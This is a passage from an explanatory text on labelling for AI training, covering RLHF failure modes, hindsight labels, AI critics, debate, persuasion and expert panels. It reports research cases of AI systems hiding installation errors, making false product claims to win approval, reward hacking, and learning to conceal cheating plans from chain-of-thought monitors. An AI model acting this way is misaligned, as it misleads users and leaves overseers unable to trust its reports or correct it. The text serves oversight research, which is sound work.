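The labeller compares two attempts according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the apparent values as scores. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption, since real people make further mistakes. If what happened fully determines what the labeller sees, a reward model with unlimited labels learns the apparent values. Reinforcement learning then makes the system's work look as good as possible to the labeller.

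The theory identifies two ways this can go wrong, both measured against a system that does what is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the system appears to do better than that ideal system because it makes labellers overestimate its work more. In overjustification, it makes labellers underestimate its work less but produces less actual value. For example, a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week could describe last week's work in 15 minutes. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the adviser learns more about the work but has no time to discuss what to do next.

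Lang and colleagues proved that if RLHF selects a system that is not truly optimal, and would not select one that is, the selected system must show at least one of these two faults compared with the optimal one.

### When hiding an error earns more reward

In one of their examples, an agent has to install drivers for a graphics card, then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The labeller sees a log, which normally contains an error message if the CUDA installation fails. But the agent can discard that message by adding a short instruction to the command. The log then looks the same as if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped.

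Suppose the supervisor values a success at 1, an honest failure at −4 and a hidden failure at −5. If a log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so the log's apparent value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

| What happened after the drivers were in place | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | 0.4 |
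| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | Nothing | −5 | 0.4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent left the error visible | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed successfully | Success message | 11 | 11 |

The hidden failure looks 4.4 points better than the reported one, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the labeller prefers it about 99% of the time. If half of all installations succeed, an agent that reports its failures has a true and apparent average value of 3.5. An agent that hides its failures has a true average of 3.0 but an apparent average of 5.7, so RLHF favours the agent that hides them.

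If the labeller also has a second record, kept outside the agent's control, that includes the discarded error messages, they can see that the hidden failure is worth −5 and the reported one −4. They then prefer the hidden failure 27% of the time instead of 99%, so most labels favour the honest agent. The supervisor's values and the labeller's way of choosing are the same in both cases.

A more suspicious labeller can sometimes produce the same reversal without better records. If q is the probability the labeller assigns to a silent log hiding a failure, and r is the extra penalty for hiding one, the labeller values a silent log at 1 − q(5 + r). This is higher than the value of a reported failure whenever q is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, as in the table, the labeller would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure to prefer the reported failure. In the researchers' simulations,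 the agent changed its behaviour at the predicted threshold.

But suspicion also penalises an agent that was right to stop. If only one installation in ten succeeds, attempting CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1. A labeller with 90% suspicion rates the silent log at −4.4, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just so that the log shows an attempt. This is overjustification, and a fuller record would prevent it too.

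### Correcting for what the labeller believed

A team that can't provide a full record might correct the labels afterwards by modelling what the labeller believed. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated labeller whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four test cases, while the corrected method produced the right one in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the labels did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

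That shortage of information can remain even with unlimited labels. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. If the labeller considers the two cases equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their values, which is 11. Values of 11 for each would fit the labels, but so would −89 for ordinary logging and 111 for discarding errors. A system trained on the second pair would learn to hide its errors, and further comparisons of the same logs could not expose the mistake.

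Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed a less demanding version of the correction that describes people's beliefs through features, because people rarely assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If a team knows about that mistake, it can treat the evaluators' praise as evidence that grasping is good, without rewarding the hand for being in front of the ball.

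In this model, an attempt's true value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the supervisor cares about it. The labeller's rating is the same sum, but uses the features the labeller believes are present. If the team knows those beliefs, and they vary enough, it can work out the value of each feature from the ratings. For example, if a labeller believes that every successful grasp was also gentle, the team can't use the ratings to separate the value of grasping from the value of gentleness.

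The method could help even when labellers see everything, because someone may read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could help to represent labellers' beliefs approximately, but their work is theoretical and does not test the idea on real labels. Until someone tests it, a team that can show the labeller the missing record should do that rather than rely on the correction, which depends on guesses about what the labeller believed.

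### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the information a labeller needs does not exist yet. Someone who rates shopping advice before the product arrives has to predict whether the product will be suitable. The advice influences that prediction, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes.

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels given after the outcome avoid this problem. In their main task, a customer buys one of three products or none. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot about it because only the chatbot can see the table of the products' features.

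The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on labels given straight after the customer's decision. For another version, the customer first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A large language model played the customer and supplied all the training labels, with 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Usefulness had its own score, separate from the customer's satisfaction:

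- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest available price for a suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $500 when a $400 television would have done scored 0.8.

With immediate labels, satisfaction rose during training while usefulness fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. With hindsight labels, satisfaction and usefulness rose together. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

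| Measure | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

People were initially almost equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a team that asked only then would have had no reason to prefer either. But on average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbots differed in usefulness by 0.59 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a change in when the labels were given.

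These results come from a setting that suits hindsight well. The outcome was a plain fact about a product, available immediately, and the training labels came from a simulated customer. But people who bought nothing received no new information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase never found out. Many real outcomes take months to appear, and some harms fall on people who will never be asked for a label.

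Simulation is meant to spare the labeller the wait for a real outcome. An AI model predicts the outcome and shows it to the labeller. Liang and colleagues argue that the prediction doesn't have to be perfect, provided the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot falsely promises 8K resolution, the promise then can't improve the simulated television. However, the chatbot could still exploit a consistent error in the simulator. If the simulator overrates one brand, training would reward the chatbot for steering customers towards it, even if everything the chatbot said about the brand were true.

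### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome can also distort a judgement. In experiments in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated the same decision as worse when it happened to turn out badly. A labeller who knows the outcome may therefore give sound advice a low reward because it happened to turn out badly.

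Suppose treatment X has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 10% chance of a harm worth −20, while treatment Y is always worth 5. X has the better average, 7 against 5. If labellers score only what happened, their average scores over many patients will favour X. But if they decide after each bad result that the adviser should have predicted it, and take off another 30 points, the average for X falls to 4 and training favours Y, which makes the system too cautious.

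Pairwise labels can produce the opposite error, because they record which treatment did better but not by how much. If the harm from X were worth −100 instead, X's average would be −1, and advising it would be a mistake. But X would still turn out better than Y for 90% of patients, so labellers who chose whichever treatment had worked out better would give X 90% of the labels, and the Bradley–Terry formula would score it about 2.2 points above Y.

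A protocol could reduce both errors by showing labellers a range of possible outcomes for each answer, with their probabilities, and asking for a numerical rating. It could also ask separately how things turned out and whether the advice was reasonable given what the system knew. The shopping experiment provides little evidence of how well such measures work, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on luck, so there was little risk of hindsight making the labels unfair.

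### Whether graders should see the model's reasoning

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning may contain a plan to cheat that leaves no trace in the final output. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that in coding tasks, an AI monitor that read the reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

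Showing the model's reasoning to graders, the AI systems that act as labellers during training, seems useful because a grader without it may reward a correct answer that came from a guess, or a test result that came from tampering. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which in September 2026 called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, recommends against it. According to The Indian Express, one of its initial guidelines is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

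The recommendation makes sense because the model writes the reasoning. In the CUDA example, the agent didn't control the fuller record, so it could improve its label only by behaving better. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can improve its label either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. When the OpenAI researchers added such a penalty and optimised hard against it, their model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Giving a grader more information can therefore make labels more accurate at first but leave the developer with less reliable evidence later.

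A developer can let a monitor read the reasoning but keep its findings out of the reward. If the monitor finds a plan to tamper with a test, engineers can repair the test or stop the run. The developer may still put some pressure on the reasoning by discarding every flagged attempt or choosing the training run with the fewest flags, because both choices favour models that don't write down their plans.

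Developers have accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders, which provides some evidence about the size of the risk. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic's report that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three Anthropic models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found a similar problem in several of its models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

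OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts in every million, too few for either of OpenAI's checks to detect, but in a very large training run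 they might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such warning signs at roughly 3%.

The review also cautions against relying too heavily on hiding a model's reasoning from graders. Training on outputs alone can still change how a model reasons in writing, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. A developer that hides the reasoning from its graders therefore has to check whether that reasoning remains informative. OpenAI says it now measures monitorability during training and before deployment.

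## Help from AI critics and debaters

A labeller with a drug reference or a complete log still has to find the problem themselves. An AI assistant can point it out, such as by warning about the drug interaction in the ibuprofen answer. A labeller who reads this warning will probably choose the safer answer. But they might also believe a false warning that sounded just as plausible, and their label would then record the assistant's opinion instead of their own. So the value of assistance depends heavily on what labellers do when the assistant is wrong.

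### How help enters a protocol

In an assisted protocol, the labeller reads the output, sees the help and then gives a label. The help can take several forms:

| Form of help | What the labeller might see in the ibuprofen case |
|---|---|
| Critique | A list of alleged faults, such as "Answer A ignores the patient's blood thinner" |
| Fact-check with a verdict | Quotations from medical sources, some reasoning, and the conclusion that Answer A is unsafe |
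| Evidence only | The same quotations without the reasoning or the conclusion |
| Consultancy | One AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong, and responds to questions |
| Debate | Two AI debaters, one for each answer, that attack each other's arguments |

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for evaluating debate.

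A protocol can show the help straight away or only after the labeller has recorded a first label. Recording a label first makes people do some of their own thinking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that earlier research found this can reduce over-reliance, or trusting an assistant more than its accuracy justifies. However, recording a first label takes extra time, and people may cling to it. No published trial seems to have compared the two orders for reward labels, so the best reason to collect a first label is that the team can measure the effect of the help by seeing which labels change afterwards.

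### Early results with critics and debaters

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gave labellers critiques written by a language model. The labellers found more faults in every type of answer tested and took only slightly longer. The increase in faults found was largest for missing content, which checking an answer's own citations can't reveal. But most of the extra faults were minor, and labellers didn't edit about 85% of the AI critiques they used. They also gave the answers lower ratings, which is an improvement only if the faults were real and important.

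Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless", but they sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

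Invented faults can do more damage than missed ones when most outputs are sound. Suppose that 10 out of 100 programs contain a serious bug. A critic finds 8 of these bugs but also reports invented bugs in 18 of the 90 sound programs. If a labeller believes every critique, they will reject 26 programs, 18 of them wrongly, and approve 2 that are faulty. That makes 20 wrong labels, compared with 10 if the labeller had approved everything. Requiring the critic to supply an input on which the program fails would expose many invented bugs, because the labeller can run the program on that input.

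In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, these debates helped both human and AI judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently improve on letting the judge answer alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in both projects judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

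### The planted-wrong-help test

Average accuracy can't show whether help informs labellers or merely sways them, because copying an assistant that is usually right also raises accuracy. To separate the two, a team needs some help that it knows to be wrong. Labellers first judge items with known answers. Some of them then receive correct help, and others receive planted help that argues for the wrong answer just as fluently. Finally, everyone labels the item again. The team compares two rates:

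correction rate = share of wrong first labels that become right after correct help

corruption rate = share of right first labels that become wrong after planted wrong help

Labellers who copy the assistant have correction and corruption rates of 100%, and labellers who ignore it have rates near zero. Informative help produces a high correction rate and a low corruption rate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran an experiment that works as this kind of test, although they did not call it one. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. In the consultancy sessions, they then questioned an AI adviser over three rounds and answered again. The adviser argued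 for the correct answer about half the time:

| First label | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Final labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

The correction rate was 74.7% and the corruption rate was 50.7%, so labellers responded somewhat more to good advice than to bad, but they still gave up about half of their right answers when the adviser argued against them. With the rows combined, correct advice raised accuracy from 62% to 84% and wrong advice lowered it from 61% to 37%, so the harm was about as large as the benefit.

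Mainstream views did not protect people from bad advice. The corruption rate was 60.5% for participants with mainstream views and 39.1% for the sceptics.

The two rates measure the adviser's influence imperfectly. People abandoned about 10% of their right answers even when the adviser agreed with those answers, so some changes would probably have happened without advice. A group that labels each item twice with no help would show how many. The rates also come from different claims, and the claims that people first get wrong may be harder. Giving correct help to some labellers and planted help to others on the same items reduces this problem, but labellers who first get an item right may still know more than those who get it wrong.

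### Opposing advocates

One possible remedy for persuasive bad advice is to always have someone argue against it. In the debate sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In the consultancy sessions, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Debate's advantage over consultancy came mainly from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. Among labellers with low initial confidence, 11.8% of right answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 40.7% after consultancy. For highly confident labellers, the figures were 13.1% and 26.7%. The two protocols didn't differ significantly in how many wrong answers they corrected. Labellers' confidence was also more accurate after a debate, with an average squared error of 0.231. The error after consultancy was 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 a person would get by always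 claiming 50% confidence.

This comparison depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. If labellers had responded in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability p, the results above imply a final accuracy of about:

accuracy = 84% × p + 37% × (1 − p)

With an adviser that is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), accuracy is about 70%, the same as with debate. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise to about 79%, so a team with a reliable fact-checker might do better with it alone than with debate. But labellers might treat a more reliable adviser differently. The adviser's accuracy may also fall during training, because reinforcement learning favours outputs whose errors the adviser misses. A supervisor who worries about this may find an adviser that is often wrong useful as a stress test.

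Carro and colleagues tested debate on less politically charged topics with newer models. People chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among other participants, who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

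However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and no group answered twice without help, so some of the improvement might have occurred anyway. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, so these labels would be a weak training signal on their own. Filtering by confidence can pick out some of the better labels. In a larger pool of the study's participants who had read a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among answers with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the answers remained.

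How a debater argues can sway judges whether or not the debater is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, created debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or rely more on an early impression, without changing the facts of the story. Across 369 participants, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. No single technique had a statistically significant effect on its own.

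The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the result doesn't measure the typical effect of jargon or length. It is still relevant, because training would also select for whatever wins debates. Debate can expose a bad argument, but the labeller still has to recognise that it is bad.

Debate also helps little when the debaters know no more than the labeller. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Carro and colleagues test debate as a way to assign rewards and report that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

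### Evidence without a verdict

A team can show labellers only what an AI assistant found, without its conclusion, instead of adding an opponent. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in a large fact-checking study. Labellers judged whether individual sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups of labellers saw different parts of its work.

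The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on about 60% of them, so the researchers could use its own mistakes instead of planting any.

| What labellers saw | Their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
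| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Adding the AI's verdict made its help more effective when the verdict was right and more harmful when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Quoted evidence helped when the verdict was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. It was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences. Showing the AI's confidence did not solve the problem of wrong verdicts, since labellers who saw only the verdict and confidence score also did significantly worse than unassisted labellers when the verdict was wrong.

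The opposing fact-checks were a simple form of debate with no replies. They neither helped nor misled labellers, who may have ignored them because they were twice as long as any other form of help. The fact-checker also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence against debate in general, but it shows that low over-reliance isn't enough, because help that nobody uses also has a corruption rate near zero.

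The success of quoted evidence doesn't show how labellers would respond to misleading evidence. The researchers sorted the sentences by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right, but a wrong verdict can follow from sound evidence. Each quotation came word for word from a web page, which prevents invented quotations but not selective ones. A planted test of this form of help should therefore use genuine quotations chosen to mislead.

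Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, they showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to a question, with a short explanation of each. On a test portion of 191 questions on which the model had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Seeing two answers did not make people less accurate when the model was wrong, but most of the gain still came from people adopting its correct answers.

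The same researchers also had the model split each question into smaller parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages but had no effect on three deception-detection tests. The researchers suspect that the parts were about the subject of the conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. The result rests on few questions, but it is a warning for safety work, because a labeller who checks only the questions an assistant selects may never consider the one that matters.

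### Persuasion through volume

Even help made up of factual claims can sway people by the number of claims it contains. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI increased charity donations over a neutral conversation by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

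The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited AI replies to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the AI was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the study's conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

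These AI systems were instructed to persuade, and most of the topics were matters of opinion, so the figures don't predict how much a critic would change a factual label. But a critic can have a similar incentive if developers train it on labellers' approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve mathematical problems and to criticise the solutions, and rewarded it as critic for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time. With limits of up to 150 words, debate training kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer than training without a critic.

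Limiting the length of AI help is a reasonable precaution, but Kenton and colleagues warn that it can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated fault. A team could ask the critic to start with the most serious fault and the evidence for it, so that the limit cuts off minor complaints first. Researchers have yet to test this rule with human labellers.

Persuasion also fades, but a label usually becomes final within minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the average effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so fading doesn't prove that the original change of mind was a mistake. A team could relabel some assisted items a few weeks later without showing the help again. If many labels revert, it should check whether the labellers forgot a relevant fact or stopped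 believing a weak argument.

### Using the test in a labelling project

A team can run the planted-wrong-help test during normal work by hiding test items among ordinary ones. It should leave the planted labels out of the training data and tell labellers in advance that any help may be wrong. The planted help should match the real help in length, tone and apparent confidence, because an obvious error would make labellers look more careful than they are. An AI model can write the planted help, and the team can select the versions that fool the most people in a trial. Liu and colleagues selected theirs in a similar way, using AI judges instead of people.

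The planted items should also be rare. If labellers see false help far more often than the real assistant makes mistakes, they may learn to distrust it and ignore good advice. But rare items make the test slow. A team needs about 250 right first labels for each form of help to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a corruption rate of 25% from one of 15% at the usual 5% significance level. If 75% of first labels are right, that means 333 planted items. At a planting rate of 2%, labellers would have to work through almost 17,000 items.

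The results also go out of date as labellers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences hardest for the fact-checker, quoted evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and the full output with its verdict and confidence score now made labellers less accurate overall. Help that improves a new labeller's judgements may therefore make the same person's labels worse after some practice, so a team has to repeat the test as its labellers improve and whenever it changes the assistant.

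## Expert panels and discussion

Colleagues can also point out errors that a labeller missed. In the careful protocol for the ibuprofen case, a pharmacist and a family doctor read each other's reasons before they gave their final labels. They formed a small panel, a group of experts who judge the same item. Each extra member raises the cost of a label, so a team needs to know what more experts contribute, and whether to pay them to discuss the item or just count their votes.

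### How a panel reaches a label

A full panel protocol has five steps:

1. The team chooses the experts. They need to know the subject, and it helps if their training differs, so that they don't all overlook the same error.
2. Each expert labels the item alone and writes down their reasons.
3. The experts exchange reasons on items where their labels differ.
4. Each expert labels those items again, in private.
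5. A rule chosen in advance settles any remaining disagreement.

Many projects skip some of these steps. Four common methods differ mainly in what happens after the independent labels:

| Method | After the independent labels | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nobody talks, and the most common label wins | Cheap; nobody can dominate | A lone expert who is right loses |
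| Delphi method | A coordinator circulates anonymous answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds | Experts see reasons without knowing whose they are | Slow; people may drift towards the average without being persuaded |
| Face-to-face consensus | The experts talk until they all agree | They can question each other and look at the evidence together | Confident or senior members may carry the group |
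| Senior adjudicator | One senior expert decides the disputed items | Nearly always produces a label | One person's mistakes become the standard |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts. A coordinator usually ends the process after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers stop changing.

Teams often combine methods. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher resolved any that remained. At a later stage, three workers voted on each item, and the senior researcher stepped in only when all three chose different labels, which happened on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%). The workers may have disagreed much more often, because the vote settled two-to-one splits without discussion.

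A senior adjudicator's decision may depend on what they see first. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist saw both annotators' answers side by side, along with the evidence each had selected from the patient's record. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with factual errors in medical text, adjudicators first looked for errors themselves and only then read the earlier comments. Looking at the text first takes longer, but it gives the adjudicator a chance to notice an error nobody has reported.

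### The arithmetic of voting

If three labellers err independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability:

majority accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the vote raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%.

However, labellers often share a blind spot. Suppose all three labellers get the same 15% of items wrong, but each is still right on 80% of items overall. Each must then be right on 0.80/0.85, or 94.1%, of the other items. The majority is right on 99.0% of those items and wrong on the shared 15%, so it is right on 84.2% overall.

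| | Independent errors | All fooled together on 15% of items |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Items on which three labellers disagree | 48% | 14% |
| Three labellers, if discussion settles every disagreement correctly | 99.2% | 85.0% |

When all panelists get the same trap items wrong, extra votes cannot raise accuracy above 85%. Discussion has the same limit if the panel discusses only the items on which it disagrees, because it never disagrees on the traps. This agreement also makes the panel look more reliable than one without the shared blind spot. A team can guard against this by recruiting people with different training and by sending a few unanimous items to a second panel.

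Some teams give senior people more votes. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), two senior stroke physicians each had 0.7 of a vote, and four medical students had 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The students' votes add up to only 0.8, so they matter only when the physicians disagree. If the most advanced student then sides with one physician and the other three students side with the other, the vote ties at 1.1 each. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weights are proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right, so someone who is right 90% of the time should get about 2.6 times the weight of someone who is right 70% of the time. A team can estimate p from items with known answers instead of assuming that accuracy follows seniority.

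### Votes and discussion in grading eye disease

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared a vote with a discussion among the same experts. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They graded each image alone on a five-point scale, then discussed every image they disagreed on, in writing and in person, until they reached a consensus. The table compares that consensus with the majority vote of their original grades on 1,813 images.

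| Consensus grade | Images | Vote gave a lower grade | Same grade | Vote gave a higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1,478 | – | 1,469 | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 58 | 62 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 25 | 118 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| Proliferative (the most advanced stage) | 16 | 1 | 15 | – |

The vote and the consensus matched on 94% of images, but most of those showed healthy eyes. Of the 210 images that the consensus rated moderate or worse, 25 (11.9%) had received a lower grade by vote, including 22 graded as having no disease. Discussion raised the grade of 97 images and lowered the grade of 16, probably because faint signs of disease are easy to miss but easy to confirm once somebody points them out. If only one of the three specialists spots such a sign, the other two will outvote them, but in a discussion that specialist can persuade the others.

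Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists, who were not retina specialists, grade the same images. A specialist then reviewed all 193 cases in which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts that resemble disease, such as marks from dust on the lens, and 16% were disagreements over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

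Some of the disagreements were about the grading rules rather than the images. The specialists drew the line between grades in different places, and some had used a different distance rule for a related condition, macular oedema. They would not have discovered these differences by counting votes. During the discussions they agreed on more precise definitions, which they described as stricter than those used in everyday practice.

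However, the 11.9% measures disagreement between two protocols and isn't an independent error rate. The same specialists supplied both sets of grades, and the study treated their consensus as the truth. If discussion had led them to a wrong grade, the comparison would have counted a correct vote as an error. Krause and colleagues suggested comparing different panels as a next step.

### Arguments about questions with known answers

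Experiments with an answer key avoid this problem. In the MicroTalk system (Drapeau and colleagues, 2016), workers answered a question and justified their answer, then read another worker's counterargument and could change their minds. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single counterargument with a live chat between two workers who had given different answers.

The workers had to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The task has awkward rules, such as counting a national official as living in the country but not counting a city official as living in the city. On 23 difficult questions, chats raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while written counterarguments raised it by 6.8 points.

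Chats were also far slower. Workers had about one chat per question, which took an average of 225 seconds. With written counterarguments, they spent only about ten seconds per question reconsidering. The chats took more than 20 times as long for about two and a half times the gain, although workers spent much of that time waiting for a partner to reply.

In a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers per question, chats raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Only 12 people took part. The researchers had chosen puzzles with a single defensible answer, so this is probably close to the best that discussion can do.

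Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why workers changed their answers. On the question of where people lived, workers made 79% of the changes because an argument convinced them and 18% because they learned something about the rules. This suggests that they didn't make most changes just to be polite, though a transcript can't show whether someone gave in to a persistent partner. The researchers considered discussion unnecessary for many ordinary training labels, since more labels of lower quality might be cheaper. They recommended it for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions, which would include an audit sample.

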